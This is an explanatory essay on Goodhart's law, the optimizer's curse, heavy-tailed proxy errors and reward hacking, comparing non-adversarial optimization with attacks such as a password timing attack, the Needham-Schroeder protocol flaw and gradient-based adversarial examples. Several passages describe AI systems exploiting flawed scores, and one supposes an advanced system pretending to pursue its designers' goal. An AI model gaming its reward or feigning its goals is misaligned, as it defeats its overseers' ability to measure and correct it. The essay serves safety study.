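# Why optimization without an adversary can be harder to withstand than attack, and where the two problems overlap

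## Accident, optimization and attack

Machines, programs and rules can fail through chance, attack or optimization. Chance failures happen when a part wears out or a situation comes up that nobody planned for. In an attack, an opponent studies the design and makes it fail on purpose. In optimization, something searches hard for a high score and lands on a flaw in the way the score works, although nobody wanted a failure. Safety engineers mostly deal with chance and security engineers with opponents. Optimization causes trouble wherever somebody sets a target, and it matters a great deal in artificial intelligence (AI) because training an AI system largely consists of searching for behaviour that scores well.

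In *Hackers Used to Be Humans. Soon, AIs Will Hack Humanity*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) mentions a robot vacuum cleaner that had to learn not to bump into things. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no sensors at the back to register a bump.

A robot vacuum cleaner with no rear sensor can hit a lamp through accident, attack or optimization. An ordinary machine drives forwards nearly all the time. If it backs out of a corner one afternoon and knocks over a lamp, that is an accident, and next week's reversing will probably hit nothing. In an attack, a houseguest who wants the lamp broken watches the machine for a day, notices that it senses nothing behind it, and arranges the chairs so that it has to reverse into the lamp. In Schneier's example, nobody wanted to break the lamp, but the training process kept whatever behaviour registered the fewest bumps. The machine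 therefore drives backwards all day, unable to sense what is behind it, which puts the lamp in more danger than occasional reversing did.

### The terms

The owner wants a clean floor and unbroken furniture. This is the *true goal* (V), which no sensor measures directly. The designers instead score a measurable stand-in, the *proxy* (U), which here is the number of registered bumps. An *optimizer* is any process that searches among options and keeps those that score highest, such as a training algorithm, a planner, a firm or a person. A *non-adversarial optimizer* does not aim at the designer's loss, though its search may cause that loss. An *adversary* is an agent that searches for ways to make the system fail, either because its aim requires the failure or because it profits from it.

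*Robustness* is the degree to which a system keeps serving its true goal when conditions change. A claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the conditions and whether it concerns the average case or the worst case. The two can move in opposite directions. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of research on attacks against machine-learning models, cites work in which worst-case robustness fell below random guessing while the averages improved. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) compares worst-case claims to mathematical proofs, in that they must cover every possible adversary and are much easier to write incorrectly than correctly.

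When an optimizer pushes hard on U, U and V tend to diverge. This is *Goodhart's law*, named after Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England. In an aside in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, he wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." (quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). According to *goodharts law or duck shoving* (Young, 2025), Goodhart had noticed that banks changed their behaviour once the authorities focused on a target. For example, they created financial instruments that the official measure did not count, and the money-supply figure stopped being useful for policy.

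In the version generally used today, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people use it as a target. With the vacuum cleaner, few registered bumps meant few real bumps as long as the machine drove forwards, and training on the bump count destroyed that regularity. Neither wording of the law mentions an opponent. The pressure comes from whoever uses the measure for control. Manheim and Garrabrant, who distinguish several kinds of proxy failure, use the term overoptimization for pushing a metric until further gains are useless or harmful.

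### One bad input in 10²³⁰⁰

A calculation in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* gives a sense of how much it matters whether something is searching. The piece is a fictional dialogue that Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2017 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the safety of advanced AI. In it, a security professional named Coral describes a program that takes one kilobyte of input per session. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose a googol of them, 10¹⁰⁰, make the program do something its designer never intended. That is more bad inputs than there are atoms in the observable universe, but still only about one input in 10²³⁰⁰.

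If the program had received a billion random inputs a second since the Big Bang, about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago, it would have processed some 4 × 10²⁶ inputs, and the chance that even one of them was bad would be below one in 10²²⁷³. With a trillion such machines running side by side, the chance would still be below one in 10²²⁶¹. So neither random testing nor bad luck will ever trigger the flaw. An opponent who understands the program may still find a bad input, because the opponent does not choose inputs at random.

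Searches usually cope with numbers this large by exploiting partial information. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an entry in an online reference work on making AI systems pursue what their designers want, describes a classic case. A program checks a password by comparing the guess with the stored password one character at a time and stops at the first mismatch, so a guess with the right first letter takes slightly longer to reject. The attacker tries every first letter, many times each to average out the noise, keeps the letter that takes longest to reject, and goes on to the second. A password of twenty lower-case letters has 26²⁰ possibilities, about 2 × 10²⁸, but the attacker needs at most 26 × 20 = 520 different guesses.

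That procedure doesn't depend on wanting to break in. An engineer trying to speed up the program might run an automatic search for the inputs with the slowest replies, and that search would also move towards the password letter by letter. If the program took the same time over every reply, the timing would guide neither the search nor an attacker.

Yudkowsky reaches a similar conclusion through his character Coral. Her listener supposes that security is hard because the programmer's opponent may be more intelligent. Coral calls this almost right: "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part." The trouble comes from any systematic force that selects for particular outcomes and so drives the program into states its designer did not imagine. The opponent's intelligence would make no difference if the program had no bad states.

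Yudkowsky picked the numbers for illustration, but experiments show the same effect on a smaller scale. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) compared random testing with directed search on AI agents in two simulated tasks, driving and humanoid walking. The directed method trained a second model to predict from the starting conditions how likely the agent was to fail, then focused the tests on conditions where failure was likely. It found failures with 198 and 3,100 times fewer trials in the two tasks. With random testing, reliably finding even one failure could take more resources than training the agent.

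If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure. Researchers therefore use simulated adversaries even where they expect no real one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defending against an attacker and measuring the worst case as separate reasons for such work. Someone protecting a spam filter has the first reason, while someone testing a self-driving car's vision system may have only the second.

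Coral's conclusion goes further than the calculation, which shows that directed search is enormously more dangerous than chance, but not that every directed search leads to the bad inputs. An adversary looks for them by definition, but any other optimizer reaches them only if they happen to score well, as driving backwards did for the vacuum cleaner. If the designers had scored the area cleaned and ignored bumps, the missing sensor might never have mattered much. Coral allows for this by speaking of weird states that are "selected-for in a correlated way", and the conclusion depends heavily on that correlation.

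### Murphy's computer and Satan's computer

Anderson and Needham named the two familiar cases, chance and attack, in their 1995 paper *Programming Satan's Computer*. The paper is about cryptographic protocols, which are short exchanges, often of only two to five messages, by which computers on a network prove who they are. Most engineers program what Anderson and Needham call Murphy's computer, after the saying that whatever can go wrong will go wrong, and its faults have no purpose behind them. A protocol designer programs Satan's computer, and has to assume that an opponent controls the network and can alter any message, so that the answers coming back may be "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

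One of their examples is a protocol that Needham himself published with Michael Schroeder in 1978. Alice sends Bob a random number and her name, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob returns her number and one of his own, encrypted so that only Alice can read them. Alice then sends Bob's number back, which is supposed to prove that he is dealing with Alice, since only she could have read it.

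Now suppose Alice opens a conversation with Charlie, who is dishonest. Charlie decrypts her opening message, re-encrypts it for Bob and sends it on. Charlie can't read Bob's reply, so he forwards it to Alice. She takes it for Charlie's answer, decrypts it and returns Bob's number to Charlie, who passes it to Bob. Bob is now convinced that Charlie is Alice. Putting the parties' names in the messages fixes the flaw, but nobody noticed for seventeen years that this was needed. A flaw in another well-known protocol lasted twelve years. Every message in Charlie's attack is properly formed, and random faults on the line would practically never produce that sequence, so a protocol can run for years without showing any sign of the problem if random faults are all it faces.

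Most real frauds were cruder. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and electricity meters in which the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting design and management blunders. The designers of one prepayment meter protected the cash value on its tokens but not the tariff code, so a token set to a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour would keep the meter running almost for ever. Someone who made such a token might have wanted only cheap power and borne the electricity company no ill will. He still counts as an adversary, because he looks for ways to make the payment system fail and profits only when it does.

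Schneier (1999), in *Why Computers Are Insecure*, adopted the contrast to separate safety engineering, which deals with random faults, from security engineering, where an intelligent adversary forces the faults at the worst time and in the worst way. He added that Satan's computer is hard to test. In his airport example, which Avolio (2003) repeats in *Comments on 15Sep03 “CRYPTO-GRAM”*, an X-ray machine can spot the knives that passengers leave in their bags by accident, but an attacker brings a knife made of a material that X-rays hardly show. The machine works as well as before, but its success with forgotten knives is a poor guide to how well it detects knives chosen to evade it.

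Security people are supposed to have a habit of mind that catches such things. Schneier wrote in *The Security Mindset* (2008) that good engineers think about how to make a thing work, while security requires thinking about how to make it fail. He recalled opening an ant farm, sold without ants, and finding a card to fill in with the address where the company should send them. His friend was surprised that ants could come by post, but Schneier was struck that the company would send live ants to anybody he named. A person can notice this without planning to do it, and Schneier argued that someone who never looks at the world this way will miss most security problems.

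Yudkowsky divides security thinking into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks and blocking them. For example, a designer might hide the password file, then encrypt it, then hide the key. The harder part is finding the assumptions the design depends on and removing as many as possible. The designer might store only a scrambled version of each password, from which nobody can practically recover the original, so that the system no longer depends on the file staying secret. This harder part is useful even without an opponent. Arbital gives the example of NASA engineers discovering that a probe's software would crash if seven planets lined up. They would fix it, however unlikely the alignment, because the crash would mean that the software does not work the way they thought it did.

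### Between the two

*What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of Anderson's textbook on the subject, sets the goal of building systems that stay dependable "in the face of malice, error, or mischance". The backwards vacuum cleaner doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. Nobody was malicious, and it was hardly mischance, since another round of training on the same score could well produce the same trick. The designers made an error in choosing the score, but the error was harmless until a search began optimizing that score.

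Non-adversarial optimization therefore resembles both computers. As with Murphy's, nobody intends the damage. The collision is not timed for the worst moment, and training would replace the trick if some harmless behaviour scored better. But a search finds the flaw, as on Satan's computer, however rare the flaw would be under random conditions. The search also responds to repairs. If the designers fit a rear sensor, training moves on to the next behaviour that registers few bumps, perhaps sitting still in the middle of the carpet.

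Arbital argues that anyone who expects a certain result from maximizing a score is implicitly claiming that every other possible result scores lower. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber once suggested that a machine rewarded for compressing its sensory data would take up science and art, since both help to find patterns. Science and art may raise the score, but the machine could score much higher by setting up devices that encrypt endless strings of zeros and then reveal the key, because data that looked random then compresses to almost nothing. Schmidhuber's proposal could go wrong without an opponent, because he had overlooked an option that a strong enough optimizer could select instead of art.

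The middle position is not always stable. A commenter on the Arbital page objects that it conflates two worries. In the first, designers optimize for X, get X, and discover that they did not want it. In the second, they optimize for X and get a system with a different aim, Y. The reply on the page is that a sufficiently advanced system of the second kind may pretend to pursue X, in which case its designers face something very like an adversary. The objection still seems fair, because the vacuum cleaner example is evidence that hard optimization breaks proxies, not that it creates systems with hidden aims.

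### The claim

All this suggests that chance is the easiest to withstand, optimization is harder, and attack is the hardest. The claim to be tested is that optimization without an adversary can be harder to withstand than attack. People can mean two different things by this claim.

The claim that non-adversarial optimization can be harder to withstand than attack may mean that withstanding it is a logically stronger requirement. Any design that withstands all such optimization would then also withstand attack, but a design could be secure against attack and still fail under non-adversarial optimization. Whether this is true depends on the inputs, actions and resources available to the optimizer and the attacker, and one could in principle prove or refute it.

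The claim that optimization is harder to withstand than attack may instead mean that the requirement is harder to specify and check. A designer who expects an attack can begin with a threat model, which describes the adversary's goals, knowledge, access and resources. With a non-adversarial optimizer, the dangerous cases are those where the proxy U is high and the true value V is low, and a designer who could list them would already have a better proxy. The failure may also go unnoticed. In a talk reported in *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022), Schneier said that an AI system which hacks human institutions without intent is "more dangerous because we might never know it happened". Both difficulties could exist even if withstanding optimization is logically the weaker requirement.

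## How picking the highest score selects errors in the score

Any proxy score U is the sum of the true value V and an error X, so the option with the highest U has a high V, a high X or some of both. Picking the highest score from a large set of options still finds good ones if large errors are about as rare as large true values. But if large errors are much more common, or tend to go with bad options, it selects mostly for error, even when no opponent is manipulating the score.

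### Garrabrant's four mechanisms

In his post *Goodhart Taxonomy*, MIRI researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways a proxy can fail under selection. Manheim and Garrabrant later modeled them formally. Three of these, the regressional, extremal and causal failures, can happen without an adversary.

In the *regressional* case, X is random noise unrelated to V, so selecting for U selects partly for noise. Garrabrant's example is choosing basketball players by height. Height helps, but the best player when he wrote was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good.

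The *extremal* case arises when a relationship that holds among ordinary options fails among options with extreme scores. Height usually helps in basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record, reached 8 feet 11 inches because of a pituitary disorder, needed leg braces to walk, and would have struggled to play. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two versions. In the first, a simple formula fits ordinary cases because the terms it leaves out are tiny there, but those terms grow large at the extremes. In the second, the relationship itself changes at some threshold, with V = U + x below it and V = U + y above it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its range, so its highest readings no longer match the damage in the usual way.

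Garrabrant also gives a mathematical example in which the score U and the true value V follow correlated bell curves, but no option can lie outside a circle around the average. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the radius is 5 standard deviations. The option with the highest U among 10,000 has a U of about 3.7 and a V of about 2.7. Among 100 million options, the highest U is about 4.5, but that option's V is only about 2. The correlation helps a moderate search, but a very strong search picks an option so close to the maximum U of 5 that its V cannot be high. At that maximum, V is zero.

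In the *causal* case, somebody raises U by some means other than raising V. Garrabrant imagines a person who wants to be taller, notices that good basketball players tend to be tall, and takes up basketball. In Manheim and Garrabrant's most direct example, a teacher changes the grades, which doesn't improve learning. In a subtler one, the teacher trains pupils in general test-taking skill. Differences in that skill had been one reason pupils who did well on one test also did well on another, so once everybody has it, the two results agree less. Causal failure doesn't occur when one only picks among existing options without changing U. For example, a basketball coach avoids it by picking tall players instead of putting the team in high heels.

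These mechanisms often occur together. The vacuum cleaner's driving backwards is mostly an extremal failure, since the bump count was reliable only during ordinary forward driving. One could also call it causal, because the machine lowered the count without avoiding the furniture.

In the fourth mechanism, *adversarial* Goodhart, another agent with a different goal learns which proxy the designer uses and arranges for high U to coincide with what the agent wants. Aspiring professional players might lie about their height. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, harmless noise in the proxy is enough for the agent to do this. The designer selects for U = V + X, where X is the noise. The agent has a goal W and moves first, favouring states in which W multiplied by X is high. Among the states that remain, a high X tends to come with a high W. Because the designer partly selects for high X when selecting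 for high U, the designer also selects for the agent's goal.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the first three categories are statistical while the fourth is about agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap or that they cover every case. It more or less accepts this as the best anyone can do. Manheim replied that every failure involving several agents is really a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. That seems right, and it matters for the comparison with attack because the agent in the model above can use the noise already in the score and doesn't need a new kind of error. Adversarial Goodhart then differs from the other categories in how the error came to be where it is, but the arithmetic of selection can be the same.

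### The best of a thousand

Suppose somebody scores 1,000 candidates and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the candidate's true value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent, and both follow a standard bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard bell curve averages about 3.24, so the winning score averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58. Since the true values and errors have the same distribution, each contributes half of the winning score on average, and the winner's true value averages about 2.29.

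That is still a good result, since a random candidate is worth zero on average and choosing by a perfect score would have yielded one worth only 3.24. With 10,000 candidates, the winner scores about 5.45 and is worth about 2.72, so searching more candidates yields a better winner, but its score overstates its value by more. Someone who faces only this problem should still take the highest-scoring candidate. Garrabrant calls regressional Goodhart the most benign of the four for this reason, and also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy is not exactly the goal.

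Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where analysts rank projects by estimated value. Even if each project's estimate is right on average, the estimate for the chosen project is too high on average, because overestimated projects are more likely to be chosen. In their simplest example (quoted in the reference page *Optimizer's curse*), three projects are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the decision-maker expects 0.85 and gets zero, even though no estimate was biased and nobody lied. The disappointment shrinks as the true values of the projects move further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced some figures that a faulty simulation had produced, but this finding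 still held.

They recommend Bayesian adjustment, which combines each estimate with prior knowledge of such projects. With the two bell curves above, that means halving every score, so 4.58 becomes 2.29. This leaves the ranking unchanged, but adjustment can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose true values have a variance of 1. An estimate of 3 with an error variance of 3 adjusts to 3 × ¼ = 0.75, while an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 1 adjusts to 2 × ½ = 1, so the second project is the better choice. The adjustment works only if one knows how large the errors tend to be. Garrabrant suggests instead using one proxy to choose the winner and a second, with independent errors, to estimate its value. People who train machine-learning models hold back some data for testing for the same reason.

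The critic of Garrabrant's taxonomy doubts that any of this is Goodhart's law, arguing that a seven-footer is still better at basketball on average than someone a foot shorter, so height is as good a measure at the top as it was in the middle. The objection is strong in the bell-curve case, because every extra point of score brings half a point of value, no matter how hard one selects. The proxy is inefficient there, but it would collapse only with some other kind of error.

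### One flawed candidate in a thousand

Now suppose that the score U equals the true value V for nearly every candidate, but each candidate has a one-in-1,000 chance of triggering a scoring flaw that adds 100 points. The true values still follow a standard bell curve, so without the flaw hardly any candidate would score above 4 or 5. Any candidate that triggers the flaw therefore beats every candidate that doesn't.

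With 100 candidates, there is a 90% chance that none triggers the flaw, and the winner is then the best of the 100, with an average true value of 2.51. Otherwise, the winner is usually the only flawed candidate, whose true value is on average no better than a random draw. The overall average is about 2.3. With 1,000 candidates, the chance of avoiding the flaw falls to 37%, and the winner's average true value falls to about 1.4. This average is lowest at around 2,500 candidates, where it is about 0.9.

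Then the average rises again. With 10,000 candidates, about ten have the extra 100 points. The bonus gives none of these ten an advantage over the others, so the best of them wins and is worth about 1.5. It takes more than 50,000 candidates to return to the average reached with 100. With a million candidates, about 1,000 have the bonus, and the winner is worth about 3.24. A perfect score would have achieved the same result with only 1,000 candidates, so the flaw has wasted 99.9% of the search.

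The recovery depends on the bonus being the same for every candidate that gets it. Suppose instead that the error has no upper limit and follows a power law, exceeding x with probability 1/x² for any x above 1. An error above 10 occurs once in 100 candidates, an error above 100 once in 10,000, and an error above 1,000 once in a million. As the search grows, the largest errors get larger and the gaps between them widen, so a difference of one or two points in true value hardly ever decides which candidate wins. The winner's true value is about 0.3 on average with 100 candidates, 0.03 with 10,000, and 0.003 with a million.

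| Candidates | Perfect score | Bell-curve error | Rare 100-point flaw | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 2.27 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.37 | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.72 | 1.50 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 3.24 | 0.003 |

Each entry is the winner's average true value. At 100 candidates the score with the rare flaw does better than the score with bell-curve error, and at 1,000 it does much worse. A designer who compared the two scores in a small trial would pick the wrong one for a search of 1,000.

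### Light tails and heavy tails

Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas worked out the general pattern in their 2023 post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the chance of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function as x grows. A bell curve has a light tail. Fewer than 1% of the draws that land more than four standard deviations above the average land more than five above it.

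Suppose that V and X both follow standard bell curves and their total, U, is 10. An even split, with 5 points of value and 5 of error, is about 70 billion times as likely as 10 points of error and none of value, because under a bell curve two moderately rare events are far more probable than one extremely rare event. If instead both have heavy tails, with probability densities proportional to 1/(1 + |x|)³, then 10 points of error and none of value is about 35 times as likely as the even split, and so is the reverse. When a heavy-tailed sum is very large, one part usually accounts for nearly all of it. If large errors are more common than large true values, that part is usually the error.

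*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states this as two theorems. Both treat optimization as keeping only options whose score exceeds a threshold t, and then raise t without limit. Both also assume that an option's error X is independent of its true value V.

- With heavy-tailed error, the average V among the surviving options falls back to the average over all options. The theorem requires V to have a finite average, the error to be subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed) and the tail of V to be lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t.
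- With light-tailed error, the average V among the surviving options grows without limit. Here the error's tail must eventually fall faster than any exponential, and V must have a finite average and no upper bound.

*When is Goodhart catastrophic* uses "catastrophic" to mean that optimization ends up no better than no optimization, not that it does unlimited damage, according to an author comment on the post. If V and the error are independent, optimization can't make the average V lower than it would be without optimization. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the post's technical appendix, gives a short proof. If the error is fixed at any value x, requiring the score to exceed t means requiring V to exceed t − x, and discarding the lowest values of V cannot lower its average. Since this holds for every x, it holds overall.

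In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study some of the cases between these theorems. In their simplest cases, the true value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. With exponential error, which neither theorem covers, selection raises the true value up to a point, after which it stays level however high the score. They call this *weak* Goodhart. In *strong* Goodhart, which occurs with power-law error, the true value rises and then falls back to where it was without selection, and among the top scorers a higher score goes with a lower true value.

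Independent errors can produce a negative correlation if they follow a power law. A poor option needs a larger error than a good one to get over a threshold, and an error that has to be larger also tends to overshoot by more. The poor options that get over the threshold therefore tend to do so by a wider margin, and the very highest scores belong disproportionately to them. "Harmful" in strong Goodhart thus means worse than moderate selection. Selecting the highest scores is still no worse than picking at random, as long as the errors are independent.

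El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that when errors have such tails, one should keep at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the options to select safely, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, that means keeping at least roughly the top half, and with 0.99, at least the top 14%. Picking only the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The rule would be far too strict for bell-curve errors. In the bell-curve example, the correlation was only 0.71, so the rule would not allow any selection, yet taking the best of 1,000 worked very well. A designer cannot tell which of these situations applies from a correlation measured across ordinary options.

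### When the errors favour bad options

Independence is the weakest of these assumptions. Kwa and Thomas expect it to fail, for example, when people rate ambitious plans, because complicated plans tend to have larger effects and be harder to evaluate. They also warn that training an AI system differs from filtering options by a threshold.

If a proxy's errors are not independent of the true value, it can be right on average for every kind of option and still lead to disaster. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 would be a disaster worth −10, while the rest have true values around zero. The evaluator scores the ordinary plans perfectly. It misjudges disasters by 100 points, half the time too high and half the time too low, so its scores are still unbiased. One plan in 2,000 is therefore a disaster with a score of 90. A pile of 10,000 plans has a better than 99% chance of containing at least one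 of these, in which case the highest-scoring plan will be a disaster. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* generalizes this example: if true values have no lower limit, an unbiased evaluator can be constructed for which harder selection drives the true value down without end. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this can happen even if the errors have the same variance for every kind of option, provided that the errors for worse options have a thicker tail.

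Light tails also don't guarantee that harder selection keeps raising the true value if the error depends on that value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error follows a bell curve for options with true values between −1 and 1 and is zero for all others. As the threshold rises, nearly all the options that pass it come from the first group, so their average true value levels off. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as zero, but it is 1, because options with true values near 1 need the smallest errors to pass, and under a bell curve that advantage grows as the threshold rises. They suspect that dependence between error and true value explains a puzzle about reward models, the neural networks that learn from human judgements to score an AI system's outputs. The scores they sampled from such models looked light-tailed, yet in other researchers' experiments hard optimization against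 reward models lowered the true value.

A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang shows how dependent errors might arise on their own. A recommender system shows content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the system has shown. The designer tests versions of the system on a simulated user, modelling the original tastes exactly but underestimating how fast they drift. Across 100,000 versions, the designer's measure and the true goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best version by the true goal had a true value of 56,539. The best by the designer's measure scored 61,099 on that measure but had a true value of 986, less than 2% of the best version's. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not offer this as strong evidence about real recommenders, but it shows that one wrong assumption about how the world will respond can produce large errors in the options that score best, even without random noise in the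 measurement.

### Features that the score leaves out

A score can also be accurate about everything it measures and still fail because of what it omits. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a world with limited resources and several features that a person values, only some of which are included in the AI system's objective. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimizing any such incomplete objective indefinitely drives overall value arbitrarily low.

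Suppose a factory divides ten units of effort between output and maintenance, and its true value is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts. An even split gives a value of 3.2. If the score counts only output, a manager who puts 9.9 units into output and 0.1 into maintenance gets a true value of about zero. With 0.001 units of maintenance the value is −4.6, and it keeps falling without limit as maintenance approaches zero. Most of the loss comes from the last, very small increases in output. If the value were instead the sum of the square roots, neglecting maintenance completely would lower it only from 4.5 to 3.2. The shared budget is therefore enough to predict some loss, but the loss is unlimited only if true value falls without limit as maintenance approaches zero.

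A commenter on *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* found the result unsurprising and perhaps misleading, because the model assumes that gaining one valued thing always means losing some of another. This leaves out waste that can be removed without giving anything up. For example, someone who has been sleeping on the floor for no reason can move back to bed and be better off in every way. Another commenter replied that real improvements always use some resources, but that doesn't address the point about waste. The criticism limits the result more than it refutes it. Early on, when there is plenty of waste, optimizing the score may improve the unscored features too. A strong optimizer eventually removes all the waste, and then only trade-offs remain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the outcome improves if the objective can refer to every feature, or if the person can revise it during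 the optimization.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether any imperfect proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy *unhackable* if raising its expected score can never lower the expected true value. This must hold across all policies, meaning all the rules a system might use to choose its actions, including rules that choose at random. They found that a proxy is unhackable only if it or the true value is constant, or if both rank every policy exactly the same way.

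Raising a proxy score can lower true value even when the proxy ranks every outcome correctly. Suppose outcomes A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy scores them 3, 1 and 0. Its only error is scoring A one point too high. A system that always produces B has an expected score of 1 and an expected true value of 1. Switching to a system that produces A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time raises the expected score to 1.2 but lowers the expected true value to 0.8. An expected score is an average weighted by the probability of each outcome, so if two scoring rules differ in more than scale and starting point, some change in the probabilities will raise one expected score and lower the other.

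If the system may only choose A, B or C outright, the same proxy is unhackable. Skalse and colleagues proved that non-trivial unhackable proxies always exist when the set of policies is finite. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects that theorem by adding a condition. If the policies are plotted by how often they visit each state, they must not all lie on a single line. The impossibility result requires a set of policies that allows small adjustments in every direction. The 2026 paper extends the analysis to systems that plan with an imperfect model of the world, and finds a similar impossibility but no matching guarantee for finite sets.

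By this definition, a proxy is hackable if some change would raise the score and lower the value, even if an optimizer would never make that change or the loss would be small. With A, B and C, an optimizer that maximizes the proxy always produces A, which is also the best outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to designers' concerns. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, under which proxy and true value are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy achieves less true value than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this as the less strict definition. Under it, whether a proxy is hackable depends on both the base policy and the policy that optimization produces.

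### Whether the breaking point can be known in advance

If the outcome depends on the tails of the error distribution, designers would like to know them before optimizing. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that this can't be done for general-purpose AI, because nobody can write down the true goal mathematically and so compute how the error is distributed. Even a perfect objective would leave errors, because training data are finite, models have limited capacity and training stops short of the optimum. Errors can grow along the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. Maier and colleagues therefore regard strong Goodhart as a plausible default under continued optimization. Since developers can't tell beforehand where it would begin, they want a principled limit on how far developers optimize.

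They acknowledge that the theorems they rely on cover particular families of distributions. If we don't know the tails, strong Goodhart is possible, but that alone doesn't make it likely, and in the bell-curve case an imperfect proxy can stay useful indefinitely. Designers can also learn something about the tails by observing the scores. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores strongly indicate light-tailed errors, although exceptions are possible. In the rare-flaw example, a winner with 100 points when everyone else has fewer than 5 should make a designer suspicious.

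But a sample shows only part of the tail. Kwa and colleagues sampled 30,000 random sequences and also ran a directed search for high-scoring ones. They were sampling from a space of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ sequences, and they say they cannot rule out worse errors somewhere in it. So the case for a limit is strongest where the optimization will go far beyond anything the designer has tested.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang ask whether an attacker could plant data that give the error a heavier tail. The designer's own optimizer, working as intended, would then find the bad option, so the attacker would not need to search for it.

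## What happens when AI is optimized against a learned evaluator

The calculations above relied on knowing how the score's errors were distributed, which nobody knows when the evaluator is a trained model. The evaluator's errors depend on the examples it learned from, and once optimization begins, the optimizer determines which cases the evaluator scores.

### The loop

Suppose a company wants its language model to give better answers. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and the company trains a reward model to predict their choices. The language model then answers new questions, and the reward model scores the answers. In *best-of-n* selection, the company generates n answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score. In *reinforcement learning*, it adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely, generates new answers, and repeats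 the process thousands of times.

The reward model learned from people's comparisons of answers that the original language model wrote. As training continues, the language model's answers become less like those, and the reward model scores kinds of text that no person compared. For example, if longer answers were better in all the comparisons, the reward model may score length highly even where extra length no longer helps. The language model then writes longer and longer answers, which is the extremal failure from Garrabrant's taxonomy.

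Engineers have the same problem when they use a learned predictor to choose designs. *Physics-Structured Surrogate Modeling and Conformal Robust Multipoint Optimization for Glider Wing Design* (2025) notes that an optimizer tends to select designs that are rare or absent in the training data, because prediction errors there make them look better than they are. The usual accuracy test doesn't catch this, since it uses held-out examples from the same source as the training data. *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* (2026) describes how errors can also build up over a long search as it moves away from the data, because each step starts from a point chosen using earlier errors.

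### One computation with two purposes

Neural networks make this search easy. A network's *gradient* shows how its output would change if the numbers used to compute it changed slightly. To train a network, a program computes the gradient with respect to the network's internal settings and adjusts them to reduce its mistakes. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* explains that one can apply the same calculation to the input. The gradient with respect to a photograph's pixels shows how to alter the photograph so that the network misclassifies it. Changing every pixel by an amount too small for a person to notice can be enough. The altered photograph is an *adversarial example*, an input that somebody has changed to fool a model.

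Someone designing a protein or a robot with a learned predictor may do almost the same thing, using *gradient ascent*. They start from a known design x, compute the gradient of the predicted score with respect to x, take a small step in the direction that raises the score, and repeat.

Suppose a design consists of 10,000 adjustable numbers, none of which affects its true value. Because of noise in the training data, the evaluator's score rises by 0.01 when some of these numbers increase by 1, and falls by 0.01 when the others do. If someone changes every number by 0.1 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.1. If gradient ascent changes every number by 0.1 in whichever direction raises the score, the effects add up and the score rises by 10. Random spot checks would therefore suggest errors about a hundredth the size of the error that gradient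 ascent finds. A designer using gradient ascent to improve the design would make the same changes as a saboteur who wanted the evaluator to overrate a worthless one.

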